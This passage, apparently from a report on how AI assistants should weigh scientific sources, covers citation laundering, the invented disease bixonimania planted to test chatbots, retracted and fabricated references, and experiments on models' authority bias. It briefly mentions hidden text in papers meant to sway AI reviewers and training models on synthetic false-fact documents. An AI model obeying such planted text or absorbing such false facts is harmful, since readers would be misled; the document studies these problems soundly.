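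Later authors mostly ignored the contrary data. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, while the critical ones received about two each. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so the bias seems to have been against the findings rather than a rival group. That laboratory never cited one of its own critical papers again, although it cited other original data on β amyloid 104 times.

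Reviews then amplified the claim. Suppose ten papers cite a review, and the review cites four experiments. Those 14 citations create 40 routes from the ten papers to the experiments, though nobody has collected any new data. In Greenberg's network, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive routes grew 777-fold, to 220,553, compared with 28 routes for the critical view. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all routes.

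Some statements also became more certain as authors repeated them. One early paper suggested that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Twenty-seven papers made this point about timing in some form, and nine of their 37 supporting citations were to papers that did not discuss timing. Three other papers cited a study as confirming the main claim, although it had found no β amyloid or related protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

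Greenberg also simulated a network in which every supportive statement cited the contrary evidence available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then became as authoritative as the supportive ones. This suggests that the apparent consensus depended on biased citation. It doesn't show that the claim is false, since biased citation can favour a true claim too.

*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports a similar pattern in 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies frequently cited one another, but only two citations went to a paper that questioned whether the operation works. Neither case was a random sample of scientific claims, so they don't show how common the pattern is. But they suggest that a language model might absorb a laundered claim because its training text would contain hundreds of restatements and very few mentions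 of the contrary data.

### Bixonimania

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease to test whether language models would filter out false information. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the experiment, drawing on a *Nature* news feature from April 2026. The disease, bixonimania, supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after exposure to blue light from screens. The team published two blog posts and two preprints about it, and the name of the preprints' lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser".

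The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 26 April. It calls a detection accuracy of 92% impressive because "this entire paper is made up", and thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy, the training school in *Star Trek*. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May. It reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals", funded by a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*.

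Other clues take a little background knowledge to spot. Both preprints define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red. The second mentions skin types Q and Z, on a scale that runs from I to VI. The reference lists include papers about bixonimania dated 2022 and 2023, before anyone had published the name. Neither abstract discloses the hoax, so a person or program that read only the abstracts would miss the plainest warnings.

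Chatbots soon repeated the claim. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of the prompts named the disease, while others mentioned only eyelid discolouration from blue light. Osmanovic Thunström said she had not expected preprints to carry so much weight. However, the blog posts were up by March and the first preprint did not go online until 26 April, so some of these answers may have come from the blog posts alone.

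The claim then reached a peer-reviewed medical journal when *Cureus* published Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra's *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* in November 2024. They studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. In one sentence, they describe bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and cite the second preprint. They add that research on the mechanism is "underway", but the preprint had only recommended such research. They may have read only the abstract or taken the reference from an AI tool, but their article doesn't show which.

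*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". During those 16 months, an assistant that accepted only reviewed, unretracted papers would have excluded both preprints but accepted the article that repeated their claim. An assistant that judged papers by content would have recognised the hoax if it read either preprint in full, but the sentence repeating the claim in *Cureus* looks ordinary unless the reader follows its reference.

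The experiment doesn't measure how often assistants repeat false claims, because it involved only one disease and the team published example answers without saying how many questions it asked. The team also had no comparison case, such as a second invented disease that appeared only in blog posts, to isolate the effect of the preprints. The test was also unusual because a search for an invented word finds only the hoax, while a search for a false claim about a well-known disease also finds accurate pages. Repeating the test with "bixonimania" would reveal little about current models, because the word is now famous as a fake.

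### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia can give a retracted finding a new audience. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. The remaining 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start. About 41% of the citations added after a retraction had no warning, whereas roughly 95% of journal citations to retracted papers don't acknowledge the retraction. One likely reason for the difference is that Wikipedia often covers a retracted paper because of the scandal around it.

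The citations that needed repair stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if an editor had removed it or added a warning to the main text. A program called RetractionBot puts warnings in the reference list, and citations it had flagged tended to get corrected sooner. Citations to papers that were cited more often in academic work took longer to correct, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

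An assistant that extracts only the main text of a Wikipedia article will miss the bot's warning. The assistant should keep each sentence linked to its reference and look up the cited paper's status itself. If a Wikipedia article and a blog post both rely on the same retracted paper, their agreement is not additional evidence for the paper's claims.

### References to papers that do not exist

Citation laundering can now also start with a reference that a language model invented. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections and estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented. Reviewers don't reliably catch them. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) document invented citations that survived peer review at leading conferences.

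Topaz's audit of biomedical papers found that one paper in 277 had at least one invented reference in early 2026, up from one in 458 in 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, from the news service of the research centre CIDRAP, gives the total as 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million. Topaz's team counted a real paper with a wrong identifier as an error, not a fabrication. When their automated system flagged a reference, it was correct about 91% of the time, so a few hundred of the 4,046 may be genuine.

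That total is far below Zhao and colleagues' estimate for a single year. One probable reason is that Topaz's team checked references that had a PubMed identifier, as Tay explains, and many invented references would not have one. Zhao and colleagues also included preprints from several other fields.

Review articles had the highest rate of invented references in Topaz's audit, which matters because other authors rely on reviews, as they did in Greenberg's network. Both audits counted papers that contain an invented reference, but they didn't measure how often later papers copy one. If two papers cite the same non-existent article, an assistant should suspect that one copied the reference from the other or that similar AI tools generated it for both.

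Editors and researchers disagree about whether to retract the affected papers. Bauchner and Rivara argue for retraction, because authors are responsible for everything in a paper and might check their references more carefully if they risked retraction. David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how much the results rely on the invented reference, and Topaz takes a similar view. An assistant can apply Resnik's test to each claim, and still use any data in the paper that don't depend on the invented reference.

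Invented references may now be declining. A headline in Retraction Watch's weekly roundup of 28 November 2026 suggested that they "may be a thing of the past". This is plausible because Queen and Zou found that recent models rarely fabricate citations. Topaz's figures were still rising in early 2026, but papers take months to write and review, so many of those papers were probably written with older tools. Even if models stopped inventing references, the existing ones would remain in the literature until publishers corrected them.

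An assistant can also cite a real source for a false claim. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions to ten models with web search and compared 761,495 of the models' citations with the pages cited. An AI judge, which mostly agreed with human raters on a sample, classified 30.6% of the citations as misrepresenting the page. The rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst model. An assistant that rewrites a cautious sentence as a firm one and links to the real source makes the same error as the later papers on β amyloid.

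### Counting origins instead of papers

We can multiply likelihood ratios only when the sources are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one source's report doesn't help us predict another's. Ten independent sources, each with a ratio of 2, give a combined ratio of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If nine of them just repeat the tenth, the combined ratio is 2. For a claim that starts at 1% probability, a ratio of 1,024 raises it to 91%, while a ratio of 2 raises it to only 2%.

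Many real sources fall in between, because some authors check a claim before repeating it. Suppose an author has a probability c of checking. An author who checks repeats the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false, while an author who doesn't check always repeats it. The ratio for each repetition is then:

ratio = (1 − c + 0.8c) / (1 − c + 0.4c)

With one original source and nine repetitions, the results are:

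| Chance that each repeating author checked | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a claim that started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 3% |
| 50% | 19 | 16% |
| 90% | 364 | 79% |
| 100% | 1,024 | 91% |

Even if half the authors checked the claim, the ten sources would be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. An assistant that doesn't know how carefully the authors worked should therefore count the claim's origins, and give extra weight only to sources that describe their own check.

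The same rule can reverse a conclusion. Suppose each of the four supportive β amyloid papers has a ratio of 2, and each of the three critical papers from independent laboratories has a ratio of 1/2. If an assistant counts the supportive papers separately, the combined ratio is 16 × 1/8 = 2, which raises the claim's probability from 40% to 57%. If it counts them as one origin because they share a laboratory and its methods, the combined ratio is 2 × 1/8 = 1/4, which lowers the probability to 14%. The right figure is probably between these, because a laboratory's second experiment can add some evidence, but less than an experiment by someone else.

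### Following a claim back to its data

An assistant can trace a claim by opening the work cited for it. It should check that the work exists, supports the claim as worded, and reports its own data. If the work only cites another source, the assistant should check that source in the same way. For the sentence in *Cureus*, one step leads to the made-up patients. Even a large citation network may not take long to trace. In the β amyloid case, the references of four reviews would have led to most of the evidence people relied on.

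The assistant should then group the studies it reaches by laboratory, participants and dataset, and check whether journals have retracted any of them. It should also search separately for studies that tested the claim and found evidence against it. Following references backwards will rarely find these if earlier authors left them out, as they did with papers critical of the β amyloid claim.

A better publishing format could make it easier to trace claims to their evidence. *Micropublications* proposes that papers cite individual claims and link each one to the data and methods behind it. A program could then follow the links without interpreting the prose, although it would still depend on someone having recorded them accurately.

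Some claims can't be traced to a primary source. One project tried to map the sources of a claim about how many physicians die by suicide. According to a reviewer's summary in *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews of "Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications"*, the project found no single primary source. Each chain of citations ended at a work that made the claim without a reference, didn't appear to make it at all, or was inaccessible.

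Tracing a claim through its citations can also end at a source that only appears to provide data. Greenberg found seven papers that cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers, although an abstract doesn't include enough detail to judge the methods. If two papers include some of the same patients and the overlap isn't disclosed, an assistant would also wrongly count them as separate sources of data.

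If an assistant follows a chain of citations and can't find the original study, the claim may still be true, because the data may exist somewhere the assistant can't reach. The repeated citations should barely change the assistant's estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. The assistant can tell the user that the claim is widely repeated but that it couldn't find the original study.

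## How language models react to source labels and to content

After an assistant traces a claim to the original studies, it still has to weigh each one. Designers can instruct its language model to give reviewed papers more weight, or to ignore review status and assess the content, but the model may do neither well. Researchers have tested this by changing the labels on a text while keeping the content the same, and by planting errors in the content.

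### The same papers with different labels

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 250 computer science research questions, each with ten papers, and asked them to recommend the paper that best addressed the question. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, venue (the journal or conference), citation count, and authors, along with the authors' institutions and h-indices (a measure of how much other researchers cite them). The team then swapped everything except the titles and abstracts between prestigious and obscure papers and asked again.

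The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases. The rate was 22% to 27% for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 63% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Some picks would have changed anyway, because the models ran at their default settings, which usually involve some randomness. Another condition gives a rough limit for this: when the team only gave elite labels to mid-ranking papers, 21.7% of picks changed overall, and 12% to 16% changed for the three commercial models. Even if randomness caused all of those changes, the swap would still account for about 17 changed picks in 100 overall, and 10 to 13 in 100 for the commercial models.

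| Papers' real standing | Share of candidates | Share of picks with real labels | Share of picks with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 30% | 52.1% | 32.5% |
| Middle | 30% | 20.8% | 29.0% |
| Low | 20% | 11.8% | 20.2% |
| Recent papers | 20% | 15.3% | 18.3% |

After the swap, each group ended up close to its share of the candidates, so the text and the labels seem to have had about equal effects in opposite directions. The last two columns would match if only the text had mattered, and the low-ranking papers would have taken the lead after the swap if the labels alone had decided the result.

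A pilot with three small models compared the labels. Venue had the most influence, with a weight of 0.35 out of 1, followed by the authors' h-indices and the citation count. Venues ranged from leading conferences and journals down to arXiv preprints, so this label overlaps with peer review status. The authors' institutions had a weight of only 0.03, possibly because the models had better clues to prestige. Institutions do matter when a model sees little else. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini review ten papers under invented author names and four real universities. In every field, identical manuscripts got lower quality scores when the authors supposedly worked at a less prestigious university.

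Jinadu and colleagues call it bias when a model's pick changes with the labels, because they asked for the most relevant paper and venue doesn't affect relevance. If a user asks whether a finding is true and the model has only an abstract, it could reasonably lean slightly towards the paper from the more demanding journal.

Telling the models to ignore prestige helped only partly. The mild instruction was to judge only the technical contribution and disregard fame, institutions, h-indices and citations. The strong one was to ignore all signs of prestige and use only the abstract.

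| Instruction | Picks that changed after the swap | Explanations that mentioned prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strong | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The strong instruction removed about three-quarters of the mentions of prestige but less than a third of the changed picks, so an auditor who read only the explanations would think the problem was nearly solved. Under the mild instruction, the three commercial models changed their picks more often than before, by about four percentage points on average. This is weak evidence that mild instructions backfire, because no single model's increase was statistically significant and the list of things to disregard didn't include the venue.

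### Reliability and popularity

A model that responds to prestige might still do well if prestige tracked reliability and the model could identify reliable sources. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with news outlets. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what share of Americans held a certain view of God in 1973. They then told each model that a named outlet had given a different figure, and asked again. The outlet's figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. Published reliability scores were available for all 132 outlets.

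The team measured source discernment, the degree to which a model changes its answer more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones:

source discernment = ρ(|new answer − old answer|, reliability of the source)

Here ρ is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model always moves further for a more reliable source and 0 if reliability makes no difference. The 13 models scored between 0.02 and 0.06. When the same claim came from two outlets, the models moved further for the more reliable one 51% to 52% of the time. Across all the models, the size of the change correlated only weakly with the outlet's popularity (0.07) and its reliability (0.03).

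A model can score low because it rates outlets inaccurately, for instance by rating a popular tabloid as highly as a careful newspaper. It can also rate both accurately but still move its answer as far towards the tabloid's figure as towards the newspaper's. To separate these errors, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each outlet before answering again. The ratings were moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores. The size of the models' changes had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, so they used those ratings only partly. Because the two errors compound, the correlation between the changes and the published scores was only 0.09.

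That is still about three times the score without the rating step, which is easy to add. It also shows that better reliability scores alone wouldn't be enough, because a model would still have to use them. Prompting the models instead to weigh their old answer and the new evidence in proportion to the source's reliability also improved source discernment, but they changed their answers too readily and abandoned more of their correct ones.

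Larger and newer models were better at sticking to correct answers and at moving towards the truth, but not at distinguishing between sources. GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time, the highest rate of any model, yet its source discernment was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for the older GPT-4o. Better reasoning often helps a model recognize an implausible figure, but knowing that one outlet is more careful than another requires specific facts about both.

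Ignoring the source isn't always a mistake. The outlet's reliability hardly mattered in the 28% of trials where the model already had the right answer and kept it. The test covered only news outlets, so it doesn't show how well models distinguish between journals.

### Types of source and repeated text

Models do have consistent preferences between broad types of source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about an invented person, building or event. Because everything was fictional, the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. The researchers compared the model's answers with and without named sources:

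source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

If a model gives the answer in table A a probability of 50% without source names and 60% with them, its preference for A's source is 10 percentage points. Most of the models preferred a government agency to a newspaper, and a newspaper to a private person or social media user. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

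Repetition could overturn these preferences. When the researchers printed the social media user's table twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's, and it made little difference whether the second copy named the same user or another one. When the researchers listed two users above a single table, the models still favoured the government's. The effect of repeated text is worrying for a system that fetches web pages, because a claim copied from a weak source may appear on many pages in nearly the same words. Instructing the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

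The models' stated preferences also did not always match their behaviour. When Schuster and colleagues asked directly which source was more credible, the answer contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found a similar gap between instructions and behaviour. It gave models a reliable text and an unreliable one, told them to ignore the unreliable one, and asked for a summary. When the unreliable text was attributed to Reddit, it influenced 57% to 87% of the summaries by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3.

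These findings fit with the near-zero scores for source discernment. Internet text often links a leading conference or a government agency with quality, so a model can easily learn that association. It contains much less information about how often a particular outlet gets its facts right. The tasks also differed. Schuster and colleagues forced a choice between two equally plausible answers, where even a slight preference shows up, while Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to revise an answer they had already given. Labels therefore seem to have the most influence when a model has little other evidence, as with an unfamiliar preprint.

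### A track record instead of a name

If models don't know which sources are reliable, an assistant's designers could include each source's record in the prompt. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a log of forecasts by two people in an invented river village. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10 of 20. The models gave a new forecast about the river 15.5 to 41.1 percentage points more credence when it came from the better forecaster. Taken at face value, the records imply a gap of 40 points (90% against 50%), so some models used nearly all of this information and others less than half.

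Five of the six models also trusted the better forecaster more about the hidden natural causes of events, such as a fever, but hardly more when the forecaster blamed a spirit. Some limit like this is sensible, because a good record in one subject may be weak evidence of reliability in another. For example, if a journal's psychology papers usually replicate, that alone is not a reason to trust its papers on cosmology.

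A single stated percentage may work less well than a log. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a test with multiple-choice questions in which two models learned what answer an adviser had predicted and how accurate the adviser was. With four options, and assuming that wrong predictions are spread evenly, the likelihood ratio for the predicted answer against any other is:

ratio = 3r / (1 − r)

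Here r is the adviser's accuracy. At 25%, which is pure guessing, the ratio is 1 and the model should not move. At 0%, the ratio is 0 and the model should rule the answer out. In both cases, Gemma and Qwen moved towards the adviser's answer. They moved further for an adviser with 1% accuracy than for one with 5%. Designers who want to give a source a particular weight would do better to calculate it in a separate program than to state a percentage and rely on the model to apply it.

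### Impossible statistics

An assistant that ignores labels has to notice when the content is wrong. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether six models notice such errors when they combine several sources. Each model read a workplace conversation in which four sources gave estimates, then gave its own. In the most important conditions, one of the sources, an analyst, disagreed with the other three. The analyst described the same sound method each time, but with statistics that were plausible in some versions and could not be right in others.

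In one scenario, the analyst reported that 75% of 2,400 customers had stayed with a company, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The usual formula shows that this is impossible:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

The reported margin was 0.03 points, almost 60 times too small. When the models reviewed this claim by itself, they identified the problem in 95% to 100% of cases.

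To measure how much the analyst influenced the final answer, Pradhan and Goley used this index:

reliance = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others)

Reliance ranges from 0, where the model followed the others, to 1, where it followed the analyst. In one example, the others averaged about 82% and the analyst said 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the analyst's interval was suspiciously narrow but still gave the analysis significant weight and estimated 52% to 55%, a reliance of 0.8 to 0.9. On average across three scenarios, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

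That average combines flaws the models could recognise with flaws they mostly couldn't. In a marketing scenario, the analyst reported a p-value too small for the study's design to produce. The models identified this flaw in at most 23% of cases even when they saw the claim alone, so it is unsurprising that they didn't discount it. In the customer scenario, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did discount the impossible statistics. Averaged over all patterns of agreement among the sources, they gave the analyst almost exactly the same share of influence as when there were no statistics. The blind spot is real, as the Sonnet example shows, but narrower than the 74% suggests.

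Pradhan and Goley also tried prompts, and found that general advice to think critically had little effect. Asking the models to check that each source's statistics were consistent made Sonnet rely less on both valid and impossible statistics, by the same amount. GPT-5.4's reliance on valid statistics fell nearly as much as its reliance on impossible ones. The most specific prompt was a checklist that named the exact errors to look for.

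| Model | Reliance on impossible statistics, before → after checklist | Reliance on valid statistics, before → after checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

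In Pradhan and Goley's study, prompting with a checklist of errors helped all six models discriminate, widening the gap between their trust in valid statistics and their trust in impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude instead that prompting produces blanket scepticism, because every model that lowered its trust in impossible statistics also trusted valid ones less, though GPT-5.4 lost hardly any trust in valid statistics. To use such a checklist, designers would have to know in advance which errors to list.

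The researchers looked for an explanation by training simple classifiers to tell from the internal activity of two of the open models whether the model had just read valid or impossible statistics. When the model read one claim alone, the classifiers scored about 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. When it combined four sources, they scored between 0.52 and 0.56. Pradhan and Goley suggest that training is the cause. In published text, technical language about methods usually accompanies good work and impossible statistics are rare, so a model may learn to respond to the language without learning to check the numbers.

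### Finding faults and ranking papers

Models asked to find errors may report too many. Thelwall followed up his test on retractions by giving three open models the full text of articles from eight MDPI journals. He asked them whether each article had "clear errors" in its methods and told them to leave out anything they were unsure about. Gemma 3 27B reported clear errors in 97% to 100% of the articles, depending on the journal. GPT OSS 120B did so in 58% to 95%, and DeepSeek R1 70B in 58% to 86% of those for which it gave a usable answer. When Thelwall checked 30 articles by hand, some of the alleged errors were not errors and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. He found two plausible cases, but both were too complex for him to be sure.

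A warning that appears on almost every paper carries almost no information. Suppose 10% of papers have serious flaws, and a model flags 99% of all papers, including every flawed one. It then flags 98.9% of the sound papers, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of only 1.01. The models in Pradhan and Goley's test had the same fault. When they reviewed claims one at a time, they criticised every valid claim too, so the researchers counted only cases where a model named the specific flaw.

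Models do better at ranking papers than at deciding whether a paper is good enough. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues gave four models the full text of 1,220 economics papers without author or journal names. Of these, 1,000 came from 100 ranked journals, 100 came from unranked journals, and AI systems wrote the other 120. The models scored each paper from 1 (reject) to 6 (accept as it is) as if reviewing for a top-five economics journal.

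All four models gave higher average scores to papers from higher-ranked journals. The papers were too recent to have been in the models' training data, and Gemma's scores tracked journal rank only when it had read much of the text. The models were evidently responding to something in the content that editors also value. But they were far too generous. For more than 90% of the papers from ranked journals, none of the models recommended rejection, and Llama 3.3's average score was 5.7 out of 6.

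Journal rank is also a poor measure of whether a paper is correct. The scores depended most on how original and important the models thought a paper was, and an original, important paper can still be wrong. Most of the models rated the AI-written papers about as highly as papers from the lowest-ranked quarter of the ranked journals, or slightly below. But GPT-4o mini rated them above papers from the top quarter, after an adjustment for length.

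Polished writing may be part of the reason, since it is no longer a reliable sign of merit. Kusumegi and colleagues found in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* that when authors had used AI, more complex writing was associated with lower reviewer ratings. Content can also be written to deceive the model directly. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes hidden text in papers that was meant to sway AI reviewers.

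### Teaching a model which sources to trust

Developers might prefer a model that learns during training which sources deserve trust, and an early experiment suggested that this can happen without anyone planning it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) further trained an open model with 2.8 billion parameters on facts about famous people, whose names they had replaced with random strings. Some of the training statements linked a string to a name, for instance by saying that "xyz" meant Cleopatra. Each of these began with one of two tags, also random strings. One tag always preceded links that matched the facts elsewhere in the data, and the other always preceded links that did not.

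In a further round of training, the model saw new statements with both tags but no facts to check them against. It then answered questions about the people more accurately if the statements about them had carried the reliable tag. Ordinary training had taught it to learn more from a source that had been right before, an effect the team calls implicit meta-learning. The effect was small, but it grew with the size of the model and with how consistently the tag predicted a correct link. When the team asked directly who a string stood for, the model did better on statements with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, a result that remains unexplained.

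*Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on artificial documents that asserted false facts, and varied how credible the people and institutions in them appeared. This made little difference to how firmly the models adopted the facts. Replacing technical language with everyday language made the models adopt them somewhat less firmly, although it also made the documents more generic. In this setting, a document's style seems to have mattered more than its supposed source, which is some reason to doubt that a model would learn more from a careful journal than from an anonymous post.

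One reason may be that real documents rarely provide the clear feedback in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' data. A journal's name appears with both sound and unsound findings, and the evidence showing which are sound often appears years later in another document. Developers could supply that feedback by labelling claims with later outcomes, such as whether they replicated. But replication studies cover only a small part of the literature, so most journals would have few reliable labels.

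Later work has aimed at narrower faults. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the model's original preferences between sources. It also worked for types of source not in the training data. But the method preserves a model's existing preferences, including mistaken ones. Pradhan and Goley suggest training on material that contains some false premises, so that a model benefits from checking them.

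### Ignoring status in practice

Judging a paper by its content alone makes sense in principle, because its venue would add little if a model could check the data and reasoning properly. But telling a model to ignore status doesn't make it do so. Under the strongest instruction in Jinadu and colleagues' test, nearly a third of the picks still changed with the labels.

Removing the labels works better, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues recommend it to journal editors who use AI. In their test, GPT-4o mini scored the same papers 0.39 points higher when they carried the name of a leading male economist. But a model may recognise a paper without its labels. In a test by Howell and colleagues, GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers after the team removed the names. To prevent this, the team had to alter the titles and abstracts, which an assistant can't safely do to a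 paper it is about to summarise.

Hiding a paper's status from the model also discards information that the model can't recover from the text. An abstract doesn't reveal that a journal has retracted the paper for invented data, and a model that reports errors in nearly every article can't make up for the missing retraction notice. Designers who hide a paper's venue from the model should still check for retractions and expressions of concern, and let those affect the answer.

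The experiments support judging a paper's content separately from its status. A model could first examine each paper alone, without its labels or the other sources, since models notice flaws more reliably that way. It should answer narrow questions, such as what the sample size and confidence interval are, and a program can then do the arithmetic. Another program can adjust the result for the paper's status. The model would combine the papers into an answer only after these steps. This takes more computation than a single prompt, and it will miss any flaw that nobody thought to ask about, including false data that look normal.

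None of these experiments included the models released in late 2026, which may be much better at judging content. Ashkinaze and colleagues' comparison of older and newer models gives less reason to expect improvement in weighing sources. Designers can test their assistant by swapping the labels on a fixed set of papers and comparing the answers. The assistant's conclusions should change very little when a paper's label is switched from an obscure journal to a famous one, but a great deal when the paper is marked as retracted for fabrication.

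## Source tiers in retrieval systems

If a system ranks papers only by their similarity to the question, its designers have to account for the papers' status separately. They can keep some documents out of the index, lower their rank, pass their status to the language model as a label, or check them after retrieving them. Many systems reduce status to source tiers, such as reviewed articles or blogs, and give every source in a tier the same weight.

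A user in 2026 might ask whether climate change will cut world income by 19%. If the designers have excluded the retracted *Nature* article from the index, the assistant won't cite it. But it may also find nothing to show that the authors withdrew the figure, and the model could repeat the figure from memory. The same thing happens if the article stays in the index at a lower rank and falls below the cut-off, which is often the top five or ten documents. Labeling the article as retracted gives the model both the article and its status, but models don't always take labels into account. An audit after retrieval can examine the article in detail, but it takes the most computation and can't recover a better paper that an earlier step removed.

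### A curated collection and the open web

The strictest form of exclusion is an index that holds only vetted documents. Einarsson and colleagues put 287 questions about Iceland and the European Union to their system twice, once with its curated collection of in-house articles and once with open web search. Five social science students who knew the subject reviewed many of the answers. They judged that the answer addressed the question in 91.5% of their evaluations of web answers and 48.5% of their evaluations of answers from the curated collection. Among the 179 questions they reviewed in both versions, web search answered 82 that the curated collection did not, and the reverse was true of eight.

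When the in-house articles didn't cover a question, the model usually reported the gap. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% of those based on the in-house articles publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of those based on the web. Excluding the web reduced coverage but not quality. Some of the gaps arose because the articles were old, and an up-to-date collection would have covered more questions.

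Excluding sources could do even more harm in science, where a narrow claim may have very little evidence. Deng and colleagues report that in a test collection of 500,000 scientific abstracts, fewer than a third of the claims had more than two relevant papers. If a claim has only two relevant papers and one is a preprint, a filter that excludes preprints removes half the evidence.

Einarsson and colleagues also tried the gentler method of listing trusted websites in the prompt and asking the model to prefer them. This raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. Enforcing the list with a program would be far more effective.

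Small technical changes also affected which sources the system cited. In the 287 web answers the team prepared for review, the system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the test of the prompt, with the same model and questions, it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The main differences were the format in which the model listed its citations and a gap of a few days. A result from one configuration may not hold for another, so designers should test the finished product.

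### Multiplying similarity by a source weight

Instead of excluding low-tier sources, a system can rank them lower. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple way to do this:

score = similarity × source weight

They chose the weights by hand for health questions and don't claim that these are the best values.

| Type of source | Weight |
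|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

The system fetches the 15 documents most similar to the question, then reorders them by this score and keeps the top five. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried it with ten questions on a collection of 120 health documents. Ten of these were misleading texts, labeled low-tier, that they had written to resemble the questions closely.

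The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. A document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, whether or not it was correct. A source's weight doesn't indicate what a document is about, so the share probably rose because most of the on-topic documents in this small collection came from highly weighted sources. The size of the gain also depended on the weights. In a check on four of the questions, the share rose from 0.50 to 0.80 with the weights above, but only to 0.55 when the highest and lowest weights were closer together.

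The weights did much less to keep out misleading documents, whose share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 places across the ten questions. Their number fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. In those two, the weights may have pushed down harmless low-tier documents and made room for misleading ones. With so few questions, the whole difference could be due to chance.

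### What the table leaves out

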